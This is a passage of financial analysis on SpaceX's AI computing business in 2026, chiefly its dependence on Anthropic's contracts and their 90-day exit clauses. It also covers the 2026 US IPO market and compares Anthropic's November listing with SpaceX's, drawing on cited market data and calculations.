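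| Source of AI revenue, Q3 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.03 billion | 67% |
| Google, Reflection AI, Cursor, Grok, subscriptions and data from X | $1.99 billion | 26% |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | 7% |

The middle line gives a slightly tighter limit on Google's contribution. In the second quarter, the segment earned $2.19 billion from everything except advertising, and new computing contracts supplied $1.6 billion of that. Grok, subscriptions and data sales therefore brought in about $0.6 billion. If they did at least as well in the third quarter, Google, Reflection AI and Cursor together supplied no more than $1.4 billion. On that assumption, the Anthropic and Google contracts together supplied between 67% and 85% of AI revenue, and Anthropic alone supplied most of it.

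Grok has grown more slowly. The same $0.6 billion was about 25% more than in the previous quarter, and some of the increase came from X. In July, SpaceX released Grok 4.5, a model for programming and office work that it trained alongside Cursor.

The purchase of Cursor is SpaceX's largest attempt to earn money from AI software. SpaceX announced in June that it would use its option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in the third quarter. SpaceX's share count rose by 405 million between the end of June and the middle of October. The new shares were worth about $60 billion at September prices, so most of them probably went to Cursor's owners. Other shareholders' stakes shrank by about 3%.

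Cursor, Google and Reflection AI together accounted for $1.4 billion of third-quarter revenue, so Cursor contributed at most that much, and SpaceX may have owned it for only part of the quarter. These facts are little help in judging whether SpaceX overpaid for Cursor, but they mean Cursor was not the main reason AI revenue nearly tripled.

### The 90-day exits

When SpaceX listed, its contracts with Anthropic and Google were nominally long-term, but either side could end them on 90 days' notice. That clause remains in Anthropic's contract, though SpaceX and Anthropic have since changed the date from which it applies.

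On 28 May Musk described the Anthropic arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those Anthropic disclosed in its own prospectus in October.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
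| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity |
| Agreements | One set of terms | Two agreements |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 and March 2027 |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and end of May 2027 |

Under the new terms, Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and the $3.1 billion monthly rate starts in December 2026, 杨 reports. That would be $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. But if Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as early as it could, it would owe for at most six months from December:

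6 × $3.1 billion = $18.6 billion.

The real figure would be lower, because one of the agreements would end about two months before the other. So less than a sixth of the headline sum is firm, and that amount would not cover one quarter of SpaceX's capital expenditure. SpaceX similarly counted only the period in which neither side could cancel when it valued its new computing contracts at $14.1 billion at the end of June.

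Losing Anthropic would quickly turn the AI segment's profit into a loss. Most of a data centre's costs, such as depreciation on the chips, continue when it is unused. If SpaceX lost Anthropic's $5.0 billion a quarter, cut no costs and found no new tenant, the segment would go from a quarterly profit of $0.4 billion to a loss of $4.6 billion. That is the worst case, since SpaceX would save some electricity and could use the chips for Grok.

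The short notice also helps SpaceX by letting it reclaim chips for its own models or raise the rent while computing is scarce, which would explain why Musk asked for it. It works against SpaceX if supply catches up with demand, and Anthropic has prepared for that possibility by signing with other computing suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda.

The 90-day exit clause also affected what investors could read. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX about filing the Anthropic agreements, and SpaceX based its case for keeping them out of the public record on that clause, according to Cape Fear Advisors. "Customer B" already accounted for 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That customer's share is now above a third, which makes it harder to argue that SpaceX doesn't depend on the agreement.

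### Paying customers or a circle of AI companies

SpaceX's chief financial officer said the new computing agreements led a "significant margin expansion" in the second quarter, and the third-quarter results strengthen that case. Since June, SpaceX has rented much of its data-centre capacity to two of the strongest AI developers in the world, which weakens the criticism, plausible in June, that it was building for a chatbot few people paid for. One of the two has more than doubled the monthly fee it agreed to pay, which suggests that the computing is good and hard to find elsewhere.

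Critics reply that SpaceX now rents chips to its rivals. KSL describes the business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's, and says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have so far overshadowed Grok. Anthropic can use SpaceX's chips to improve and sell models that compete with Grok and Cursor.

This also differs from what SpaceX told investors in its prospectus, which put the market for AI business software at more than nine times the market for AI infrastructure. So far, its big customers have been in infrastructure. Shareholders may be as content with income from renting out chips as with any other income, but that business would need to grow enormously to justify a valuation based on the software market.

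The more serious objection is that some of the tenants' money may come from investors and lenders rather than customers. An AI developer that spends more than it earns sells shares or borrows to cover the difference, then pays some of that money to SpaceX, which reports it as revenue. SpaceX's growth encourages investors to put more money into AI, including into the developer that pays the rent. Although the payments are real, this cycle could grow for years without enough people outside it buying AI.

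How well this describes SpaceX depends on the tenant. It doesn't fit Google, whose parent Alphabet is among the most profitable companies in the world and can pay the rent from its own earnings. It only partly fits Anthropic, which was spending more cash than it took in when SpaceX listed, so investors were covering some of its bills. But Anthropic was also earning tens of billions of dollars a year from businesses, so some of the rent SpaceX collects comes indirectly from companies that use Claude.

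Even partly circular funding matters for SpaceX because it ties two risks together. If investors lost faith in AI, Anthropic would find it harder to pay for computing just as SpaceX found it harder to raise money. An ordinary landlord who loses a tenant can usually still borrow, but SpaceX might lose its largest AI customer and its access to cheap capital in the same month, while its data centres are still half built.

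Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argues that businesses outside the technology sector ultimately need to pay for the AI boom, EconoTimes reported. SpaceX doesn't disclose in its filing which industries its AI customers are in or how much of its AI revenue comes from outside technology. By the estimates above, Anthropic and advertising on X account for about three-quarters of that revenue, so direct sales of AI to other kinds of business must be small.

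EconoTimes also cites the research firm Gartner, which estimates that data-centre owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030, against at most $3.6 trillion in revenue linked to AI. The $4.9 trillion gap is a rough measure. It overstates the shortfall because data centres built in 2029 will go on earning after 2030, but understates it because revenue also has to cover electricity and staff. Even so, it shows that the industry as a whole is still counting on outside money, and SpaceX can't be sure of finding tenants if the rest of the industry runs into trouble.

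Musk accepts much of this about other companies. In October he said that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that had no substantial revenue beyond AI data centres, and that more than 200 neoclouds faced failure or mergers, according to 杨. He argued that SpaceX was different because it also had Starlink and rockets. He had an interest in drawing that contrast, but if he is right, lenders are financing SpaceX's data centres because of its other businesses and would not do so for the rent from Anthropic alone.

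SpaceX has paying customers, and most of them are AI developers, so both sides are right about the present. They disagree about whether the rent will last long enough to cover the cost of the chips.

### The figures that would decide it

Anthropic's decisions in 2027 will be the most direct evidence. If it is still paying about $3.1 billion a month that summer, after both of its exit options have become available, it will have stayed by choice. A renewal at a much lower price would support the critics almost as much as a departure. The baseline for comparison is the roughly $68,000 a year per chip that Anthropic was to pay in June 2026, though newer chips should cost more.

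AI operating profit in the first quarter of 2027 should show whether rents are growing faster than costs. At the new rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, $4.3 billion more than in the third quarter of 2026. Spread over five years, the $32 billion that SpaceX spent on AI assets in the spring and summer would add about $1.6 billion a quarter in depreciation. Power, staff and later purchases will use up some of the remaining $2.7 billion or so, but the segment's profit should still rise well above $431 million. If it doesn't, spending on Grok and Cursor is probably using up the added rent.

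Musk's nearer target is revenue at a yearly rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026. That means $8.3 billion in a month, compared with a monthly average of $4.9 billion in the third quarter. Full payments from Anthropic and Google would supply between half and two-thirds of the increase. The rest would have to come from Starlink, launches, Cursor, Grok or new tenants. SpaceX could therefore hit the target while becoming more dependent on Anthropic.

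Cash burn would be the clearest measure of whether SpaceX can pay for its own growth, but the October agreement to lease about $40 billion of chips and related equipment will make it harder to interpret. Leasing spreads payments over years and may not be reported as capital expenditure. Lower cash burn in 2027 could therefore reflect a change in how SpaceX pays for chips rather than a slowdown in building. To compare 2027 fairly with 2026, investors will need to add new lease obligations to capital expenditure.

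SpaceX's accounts cannot show whether the companies that rent its computing capacity earn enough to pay for it without new investment. The relevant figure is Anthropic's cash from operations after its computing bills. If that is positive while Anthropic pays SpaceX the full rate, the argument that the funding is circular becomes much weaker.

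## How SpaceX changed the 2026 market for new listings

Most AI developers still depend on investors for cash, so SpaceX's sale mattered to other companies. A success could encourage investors to buy the next new listing, or it could leave them with less money for it. Devin Ryan, who heads financial technology research at Citizens JMP, took the hopeful view on the day of the debut. He argued that it mattered most as a signal to private companies still waiting to list (Richmond, 2026, in *Wall Street Analyst*).

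There is little sign that many of those companies responded. IPOs raised far more money in 2026 than in any recent year, but SpaceX and Anthropic took at least 70% of it.

### More money from fewer companies

Renaissance Capital publishes the most consistent public count. The table combines its *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review* (2025), *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) and *2Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026).

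| Period | Raised in US IPOs | Number of IPOs |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $142.4 billion | 397 |
| 2022 | $7.7 billion | 71 |
| 2024 | $29.6 billion | 150 |
| 2025 | $44.0 billion | 202 |
| First half of 2025 | $15.5 billion | 97 |
| First half of 2026 | $114.7 billion | 82 |
| First half of 2026, without SpaceX | $39.7 billion | 81 |

Even without SpaceX, IPOs raised more than twice as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but fewer companies listed. The median IPO in 2025 raised only $15 million, so the drop in listings may only mean that fewer very small foreign companies came to the US market. Large IPOs became more common. Nine companies besides SpaceX raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter alone, compared with ten in all of 2025.

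Other firms publish quite different totals, mainly because some include special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC has no business of its own. It raises money in an IPO and then looks for a private company to merge with. Renaissance Capital excludes SPACs, closed-end funds and companies worth less than $50 million.

Stout (2026), an advisory firm, counted 186 IPOs raising $134.2 billion in the first half of 2026. That is 104 more IPOs and $19.5 billion more than Renaissance Capital counted. The difference averages about $188 million per extra IPO, close to the $187 million that the average SPAC raised in 2025, so SPACs probably explain most of the gap.

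Providers also differ on whether to include over-allotment shares. SpaceX's sale counts as $75 billion without them and $86.25 billion with them.

### Whether SpaceX outraised the previous two years

Renaissance Capital's review in July said SpaceX had raised more than all US IPOs of the previous two calendar years combined, and many news reports repeated the claim. It is true on the firm's own count, but only just. In billions of dollars,

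2024 and 2025 together: 29.6 + 44.0 = 73.6

SpaceX: 75.0

The claim is false if one includes SPACs. In 2025 alone, 138 SPACs raised $25.8 billion. Adding that brings the two-year total to at least $99.4 billion, more than SpaceX raised even with the over-allotment shares.

The comparison also flatters SpaceX because both years were weak. In 2021 companies raised almost twice as much as SpaceX did.

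### Whether 2026 broke the annual record

By the end of June, IPOs in 2026 had raised 81% of the 2021 total, according to Renaissance Capital. By 8 September they had raised $146 billion, according to the firm's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026), so the 2026 total had passed 2021's before Anthropic sold any shares.

The 2026 total was further from the record by Bloomberg's count, at $160.6 billion by 19 August against $195.2 billion for 2021, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨兽登场，要刷新全球IPO纪录* (2026). Over-allotment shares explain most of the gap between Bloomberg's and Renaissance Capital's totals for 2026, since Bloomberg includes SpaceX's. They can't explain the $53 billion gap for 2021, because banks' over-allotment options rarely exceed 15% of an offering, which would be about $21 billion that year. Bloomberg must therefore also count some kinds of offering that Renaissance Capital leaves out.

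Anthropic's sale in November settled the matter on both counts. Adding only its initial $81.3 billion, and no other IPO since late summer, gives

Renaissance Capital: 146 + 81.3 ≈ $227 billion, against $142 billion in 2021

Bloomberg: 160.6 + 81.3 ≈ $242 billion, against $195 billion in 2021.

If SPACs were included, 2021's total would probably still be higher than 2026's. SPACs raised roughly $160 billion in 2021, which would bring that year's total to about $300 billion. At their first-half pace, SPACs would add only about $40 billion to the 2026 total.

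### The market without the two giants

A third data provider, Dealogic, counted IPOs in 2026 up to Anthropic's first day of trading. The Nasdaq had 64, which raised $201.8 billion, and the New York Stock Exchange had 42, which raised $20.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026).

| US IPOs in 2026, to 19 November | Raised | Number |
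|---|---|---|
| All | $222.6 billion | 106 |
| Without Anthropic | $141.3 billion | 105 |
| Without Anthropic and SpaceX | $55 billion to $66 billion | 104 |

The last line is a range because it depends on whether Dealogic included SpaceX's over-allotment shares. Both ends of the range are above the $44.0 billion that Renaissance Capital recorded for 2025 and less than half its total for 2021, so the rest of the market had a decent year but was far from a boom.

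Renaissance Capital put the total without SpaceX at $71 billion in early September, more than Dealogic's figure two months later. The likely reason is SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker that raised $26.5 billion in July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its shares already traded in Seoul, so one provider may count its American listing as an IPO while another does not.

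### How one IPO can affect the next

A company can't be sure what investors will pay for its shares until it tries to list, which requires it to pay banks, publish its accounts and risk an embarrassing withdrawal. If a similar company has just listed, its share price provides part of the answer beforehand. Benveniste, Busaba and Wilhelm model this problem in *Information Externalities and the Role of Underwriters in Primary Equity Markets* (2002). In their model, the first company in a new industry bears the cost of finding out how investors value the industry, and others can then list at lower cost. In Alti's model in *IPO Market Timing* (2005), a high price for the first company attracts more followers than a low price deters.

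*IPO Market Cycles* (Lowry and Schwert, 2002) tested how waves of IPOs arise, using data on the whole US market from 1960 to 1997 and on individual companies from 1985 to 1997. It found that first-day gains and the number of IPOs both run in streaks, and that more companies go public after a period of high gains. This seems to support the idea that a good debut encourages other companies to go public.

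They attribute the streaks mainly to what banks and companies learn from investors' response to the offer between filing and listing. If the response is better than expected, first-day gains are higher and more companies file soon afterwards. The average first-day gain at the time a company files doesn't predict how far its own shares will rise.

SpaceX's listing gave other companies unusually little information about investor demand, because its fixed price showed only that enough buyers would pay $135 a share. SpaceX's mix of rockets, satellites and AI also makes it a poor guide to what investors would pay for a smart ring maker or a sandwich chain.

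Pástor and Veronesi (2005) argue instead, in *Rational IPO Waves*, that many companies list at once because conditions suit all of them, even if they don't learn from each other. Investors may accept lower returns, which raises share prices, or they may expect higher profits. Uncertainty about new companies' profits can also help, because it leaves room for a few enormous successes. They found that IPO waves tend to follow high market returns and precede low ones.

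The market for new listings was already growing before SpaceX's debut in June 2026, which suggests that SpaceX did not start the wave. IPOs raised $44 billion worldwide in the first quarter, up 47% from a year earlier, according to LSEG figures in BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test U.S. market depth despite volatility* (2026). Cerebras, which designs AI chips, raised $6.4 billion in May after pricing its shares well above a range it had already increased. In late June, Will Connolly of Goldman Sachs said the market was fully active for the first time since 2021, even without counting SpaceX, according to 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX领衔，美国上半年股票发售额达2510亿美元，创历史新高*. Investors' appetite for AI may have helped both SpaceX and Cerebras.

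Claims about space companies have a similar problem. *SpaceX's record IPO is pulling a wave of space startups into orbit* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the IPO to record first-quarter funding for space start-ups. That quarter ended more than two months before the IPO, so only the expectation of a listing could have increased that funding.

### Whether investors sold other shares to buy SpaceX

A big IPO can also hurt other companies, because investors may sell those companies' shares to pay for it. There was some evidence of this in late May, before the debut, when large mutual funds and index funds were setting aside cash and trimming their holdings of big companies, according to *US funds trim large-cap holdings ahead of SpaceX IPO* (Rajan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

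Hedge funds sold the seven largest technology stocks just before SpaceX began trading, and some added bets against them, according to Reuters' *Hedge funds sold broader tech ahead of SpaceX IPO, JPMorgan data shows* (2026). A fund that tracks those seven stocks lost 2.4% in a week. Quartz (2026) reported that small investors sold more individual stocks than they bought for three days in a row, which last happened in March 2020.

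These sales are consistent with investors needing cash to buy SpaceX shares, but they don't prove it. Investors were also buying shares in chipmakers and funds that hold financial companies in the same period, so they weren't simply raising cash. A hedge fund that bets against a stock also has a view about that stock, whatever else it plans to buy.

The investment firm ARK gives a clearer example because it publishes its trades every day. It sold almost $280 million of other stock in the week before the listing and then bought about 3.29 million SpaceX shares, according to Coin Insider. At the first day's closing price those shares were worth

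3.29 million × $160.95 ≈ $530 million,

so the sales could have paid for about half of them. ARK also sold shares in Rocket Lab, a smaller launch company, on the day of the debut, as Stocktwits' *Cathie Wood Goes All-In On SpaceX Debut* reported. Duprey (2026), in *SpaceX's IPO Was Enormously Successful*, saw the debut as part of a wider trend in which investors put money into the leader of an industry and become pickier about everyone else.

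Even ARK's trades are hard to interpret. Its main fund took in a record $4.6 billion just before the debut and lost $6.2 billion in the next session, according to Bloomberg's *Billions in SpaceX IPO Arb Trades Rattle ETFs Including ARKK* (2026). Some large investors seem to have used the fund to get indirect access to SpaceX's IPO, so ARK made some of its trades in unusual conditions.

The $86 billion that investors paid SpaceX was only about 0.12% of the $69 trillion that US shares were worth at the end of 2025. But a smaller company going public competes for a much smaller pool, the money that fund managers are ready to put into new listings in a given month. Nobody publishes the size of that pool, and SpaceX may have used up a good part of it.

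### Who listed and who held back

Bankers expected a busy second half. Keith Canton of JPMorgan predicted at least ten more IPOs of $1 billion or more, 杨 reported. The queue included Csquare, a data-centre company, and the restaurant groups Inspire Brands and Jersey Mike's. Eddie Molloy of Morgan Stanley was more cautious, saying that AI companies' need for capital was driving the market and that some other companies were still waiting.

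Some summer listings succeeded. Shares in Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys and runs apps, rose 43% at their debut, according to *Q3 2026 IPO Market Opens at Record Pace* (2026). SK Hynix's listing was larger than any US IPO before SpaceX's, but a sale of that size takes months to prepare, so SpaceX's debut can't have prompted it.

The rest of the market was quiet. Renaissance Capital's total for the year rose by $31.3 billion between the end of June and 8 September, and that almost certainly includes SK Hynix. If so, all other companies raised

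31.3 − 26.5 = $4.8 billion

in those ten weeks. In July and August 2025, IPOs of at least $100 million had raised $6.5 billion.

New filings are a better test of whether SpaceX encouraged other companies, because a company can file publicly soon after seeing a good debut. Renaissance Capital counted 59 first filings in June, July and August 2026, compared with 73 in the previous three months and 76 in the same months of 2025. Companies can file confidentially at first, so the count may not yet include some that SpaceX encouraged. Still, filings fell, while Lowry and Schwert's results suggest they should rise after good news.

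By October, EG Group, Holtec, Oura, SB Energy and Bamboo Insurance had postponed large offerings, according to Ecorazzi's *Wall Street’s IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Oura, which makes smart rings, pulled out hours before it was due to set its price. Gravitics, which develops space systems, cut its offering by 60%, according to Chittum's *Is Anthropic the IPO market’s last hope for 2026?* (2026). In South Korea, shares of Elice Group fell 32% on their first day as investors worried about AI.

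Jay Ritter, the IPO scholar, blamed the sellers for wanting too much. "It's a question of price," he told Chittum. SB Energy, which develops power plants for data centres, is a good example. It reportedly wanted a valuation of $50 billion after earning $213 million of revenue in 2025, which is

50 ÷ 0.213 ≈ 235 times sales.

SpaceX had sold its shares at about 94 times revenue. If SB Energy concluded from that price that investors would pay almost anything for a company tied to AI, it was wrong.

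Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital told Chittum that one IPO can also help or hurt the next because investors who make money on new shares tend to put it into later offerings. SpaceX's IPO buyers were together down $17 billion on 5 August and up $10 billion on 30 September, assuming they had kept their shares. Oura withdrew in September, when those buyers were ahead, so losses on SpaceX don't explain its trouble well. Kennedy pointed instead to recurring fears about AI. He told ION Analytics that the boom contains "mini-cycles" of enthusiasm and doubt, and that companies with little revenue are the first to pull back when doubt returns.

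The clearest case of a giant sale displacing smaller ones involves Anthropic. Dobler (2026), in *Bank-of-America-Chef*, reported that Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, said in mid-November that Anthropic's offering was pushing others into 2027. EconoTimes reported him as saying that these companies wanted to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's shares and that their own sales were still viable. That suggests a delay of a few months rather than a lasting loss of funding. Kennedy had told Chittum in October that a successful Anthropic sale could lift the market well into 2027, so the sale may first delay other listings and later help them.

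## What Anthropic's listing added, and where OpenAI stands

On 18 November 2026, five months after SpaceX's debut, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. Anthropic has no satellite business and is not led by Elon Musk, so its sale is more direct evidence of whether investors will fund an AI developer. It is weaker evidence of whether they will fund heavy losses, because Anthropic was close to breaking even. OpenAI would be a better test of that, but it does not plan to list until 2027.

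### How Anthropic set its price

Anthropic returned to the customary price range that SpaceX had abandoned. On 10 November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, a sale of about $61 billion according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Eight days later it sold more shares at a higher price:

980 million × $83 = $81.3 billion,

a third more than it had first planned. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing other press reports, put the increase down to strong demand. Because investors' orders could change the terms, the $83 price is better evidence of demand than SpaceX's $135.

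On 9 November, before Anthropic published its price range, a company representative emailed bankers terms of about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then wrote again to say the figures were wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those terms would have raised at most $69.3 billion, which the final sale also exceeded.

Anthropic's offering initially raised $81.3 billion. That was more than SpaceX's initial $75 billion but less than the $86.25 billion SpaceX reached with its over-allotment shares, so for two days it was debatable whether Anthropic had broken SpaceX's record. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that its underwriters had bought all 147 million of their over-allotment shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that. The rest went to its seven co-founders,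 who each sold nearly 3.4 million shares for about $280 million.

Seven technology companies also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares directly from Anthropic at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Their purchases are weaker evidence of investor support because these companies sell chips or computing, and some of their money may come back to them as Anthropic builds data centres. Even without these purchases, Anthropic's offering was 8% larger than SpaceX's.

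### The first day of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and rose as high as $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that they then slipped to $92.60 in after-hours trading, still 12% above the offer price.

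Investors who bought Anthropic at the opening trade had lost 13% by the close, whereas those who bought SpaceX at $150 on its first day had gained 7%. The wider market probably contributed to Anthropic's fall. The Nasdaq Composite was up 1.5% just after trading began but ended the day down 2.3%. Major US indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Measured from its IPO price, Anthropic still beat the Composite by about 19 percentage points.

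The usual way of setting a price did not spare Anthropic the cost that critics had blamed on SpaceX's fixed price. By Jay Ritter's measure of money left on the table, Anthropic gave up

($97.17 − $83) × 1.127 billion ≈ $16.0 billion,

compared with $16.7 billion for SpaceX. This fits Lowry and Schwert's finding that unexpectedly strong orders tend to come before large first-day gains. It also suggests that SpaceX would have left a lot of money on the table even if it had published a range.

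### The two sales compared

Most of Anthropic's figures in the table come from its prospectus, as reported by Inquisitr, Bot Mutiny and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The cash flow figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus. The share set aside for individuals comes from *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). In the table, the latest quarter is the first quarter of 2026 for SpaceX and the third for Anthropic.

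| | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $18.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, latest quarter | $4.7 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, latest quarter | −$1.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Net result, latest quarter | −$4.3 billion | −$23.3 billion |
| Cash | Burned $9.1 billion in the quarter | Gained $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Pricing | Fixed at $135 | Range of $70 to $78, then $83 |
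| Raised from the public | $86.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Market capitalisation at offer price | $1.77 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Free float | About 5% | About 8% |
| Set aside for individuals | Up to 30%, of which they got about 20% | Up to 20% |
| Lock-up | Staged over 180 days for most holders, 366 days for Musk | Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day |
| Control | Musk has 82% of votes | Founders have 50.1% of most votes, and a trust elects most of the board |
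| Price-to-sales, 2025 revenue | 94 | About 240 |
| Price-to-sales, latest quarter times four | 94 | About 16 |
| First-day change | +19% | +17% |

Many reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion rather than $1.1 trillion. The larger figure is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares that employees and others may receive later. SpaceX's $1.77 trillion leaves out employees' options, so the fair comparison uses only the shares that exist. Anthropic's filing of 10 November gave 13.09 billion, and the company later added 155 million to the sale:

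(13.087 + 0.155) billion × $83 ≈ $1.10 trillion.

The same share count gives the $1.3 trillion valuation at the first close reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). Including the options and stock awards listed in the filing would raise the value at the offer price to about $1.34 trillion. The $1.5 trillion estimate would require roughly 2 billion more shares, so it must include some other kind of share.

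Anthropic's net loss is the most misleading number in the table. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the notes also became more valuable, and accounting rules made the company record that increase as a loss even though no cash left it.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing it had rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. The third quarter also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

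By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion. SpaceX burned more than that in 2025 alone. Yet in June commentators had grouped Anthropic with companies that burn billions.

The new money is mainly for future spending. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, some of it rented from SpaceX. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and the November sales added $117.6 billion before fees. Together these cover less than a third of its commitments. Like SpaceX's investors, Anthropic's were therefore betting that the company's revenue would keep growing or that others would put in more money later.

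Measured by price-to-sales multiple, Anthropic looks two and a half times as expensive as SpaceX on 2025 revenue, but about a sixth as expensive on the latest quarter's. Anthropic had grown so fast that its 2025 revenue is nearly useless for this comparison. By November SpaceX had grown quickly too. At its $135 offer price and third-quarter rate of revenue, its multiple was about 31, roughly twice Anthropic's, so investors were not paying extra for a company because it did only AI.

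### What the comparison can show

Anthropic's sale is evidence against the idea that investors will fund AI only alongside a business like Starlink, or only when Musk is in charge. Anthropic has neither, and investors bought more of its stock than of SpaceX's. Starlink or Musk may still explain the demand for SpaceX, since its buyers may have had different reasons from Anthropic's.

A looser version of the Starlink explanation is still possible. Investors may want a business that already covers most of its costs, whatever that business is. SpaceX had Starlink's profits, and Anthropic's revenue from Claude nearly covered its costs.

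Anthropic's buyers accepted much the same terms as SpaceX's, which also weakens the idea that SpaceX's buyers accepted almost no say in the company because of their faith in Musk. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the law requires the company to weigh its public mission against shareholders' profits. Investors seem willing to give up control of a company they badly want to invest in, even if Musk doesn't run it.

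Anthropic's shares were less scarce than SpaceX's because its free float was larger and its staff could add to it on the first day. EconoTimes valued employees' holdings at $232.5 billion at the offer price. Employees could have sold at most about $23 billion of that, which would have raised the float from 8% to about 10%. Anthropic's shares still rose nearly as much as SpaceX's had. But a 10% float is also small, and one day's trading in each company is very little evidence.

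### Whether SpaceX's reception carried over

There is only weak evidence that Anthropic hurried its listing after SpaceX's June debut, set a price range well above its last private valuation, or received more orders for its shares when SpaceX's shareholders were doing well. One would expect all three if the debut had encouraged Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, ten days before SpaceX sold any shares. The same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that a debut could come as soon as the autumn, and it did. In August some reports said September was possible, and The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* said the public filing would probably come soon after 7 September. Anthropic published it on 26 October. A weak SpaceX share price doesn't explain the delay,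 because the shares stayed above their offer price throughout September and did worse in October.

The range was not especially ambitious either. Bot Mutiny calculated that the range valued Anthropic at $1.12 trillion to $1.24 trillion, including options and stock awards. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion on 28 May, two weeks before SpaceX's debut. If the May valuation counted the same kinds of share, the range was 16% to 29% higher. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, and that growth can easily explain the higher valuation even if SpaceX's debut had no effect.

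Orders for Anthropic's shares were strong in November even though SpaceX's shares were close to their offer price, which left its IPO buyers with little profit to reinvest. On Anthropic's second day of trading, SpaceX fell about 5%. Some investors may have sold SpaceX to buy Anthropic, now that they could own a large AI developer without also owning a rocket business. The fall is weak evidence that they did, because news about SpaceX's lenders came out at the same time.

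Anthropic's own results are the better explanation for its reception. They were not uniformly good. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue. But the slowdown seems to have stopped there. Inquisitr reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at a yearly rate of $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. That is a rise of about 14%, and three months at that pace would give

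1.14³ − 1 ≈ 48%,

almost the same as in the third quarter.

SpaceX's listing may still have helped Anthropic's in ways that are hard to detect. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led both sales, so they had recently learned which funds would put billions into a new AI listing. Nasdaq's new 15-day rule also let Anthropic become eligible to enter the Nasdaq-100 around 11 December, which gave traders a reason to buy early.

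### Lessons from SpaceX

Anthropic's approach to insider sales is the clearest sign that it learned from SpaceX. The Standard, citing The Information, reported in August that Anthropic was considering letting existing shareholders sell in the IPO and setting lock-ups longer than the usual 180 days. SpaceX had not allowed such sales in its IPO, and its first large lock-up release had just taken place. Letting some holders sell at the start reduces the number waiting to sell later.

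Existing holders supplied only 2.4% of the 980 million shares, and all of those came from the founders. Letting staff sell on the first day probably mattered more, because thousands of employees could raise some cash without waiting for the first quarterly results. Anthropic's announcements of its filing, price and closing don't mention SpaceX, so the only evidence for a link is the timing and the press report.

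Investors and analysts mostly treated Anthropic's listing as a new test. Callie Cox, who directs investment strategy at the advisory firm Plancorp, called it "an important barometer for investors' AI appetite" (Dina, 2026). She also warned that popular IPOs rarely do well straight away. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told The Guardian that the sale was a critical step in reassuring the market but "really just the beginning".

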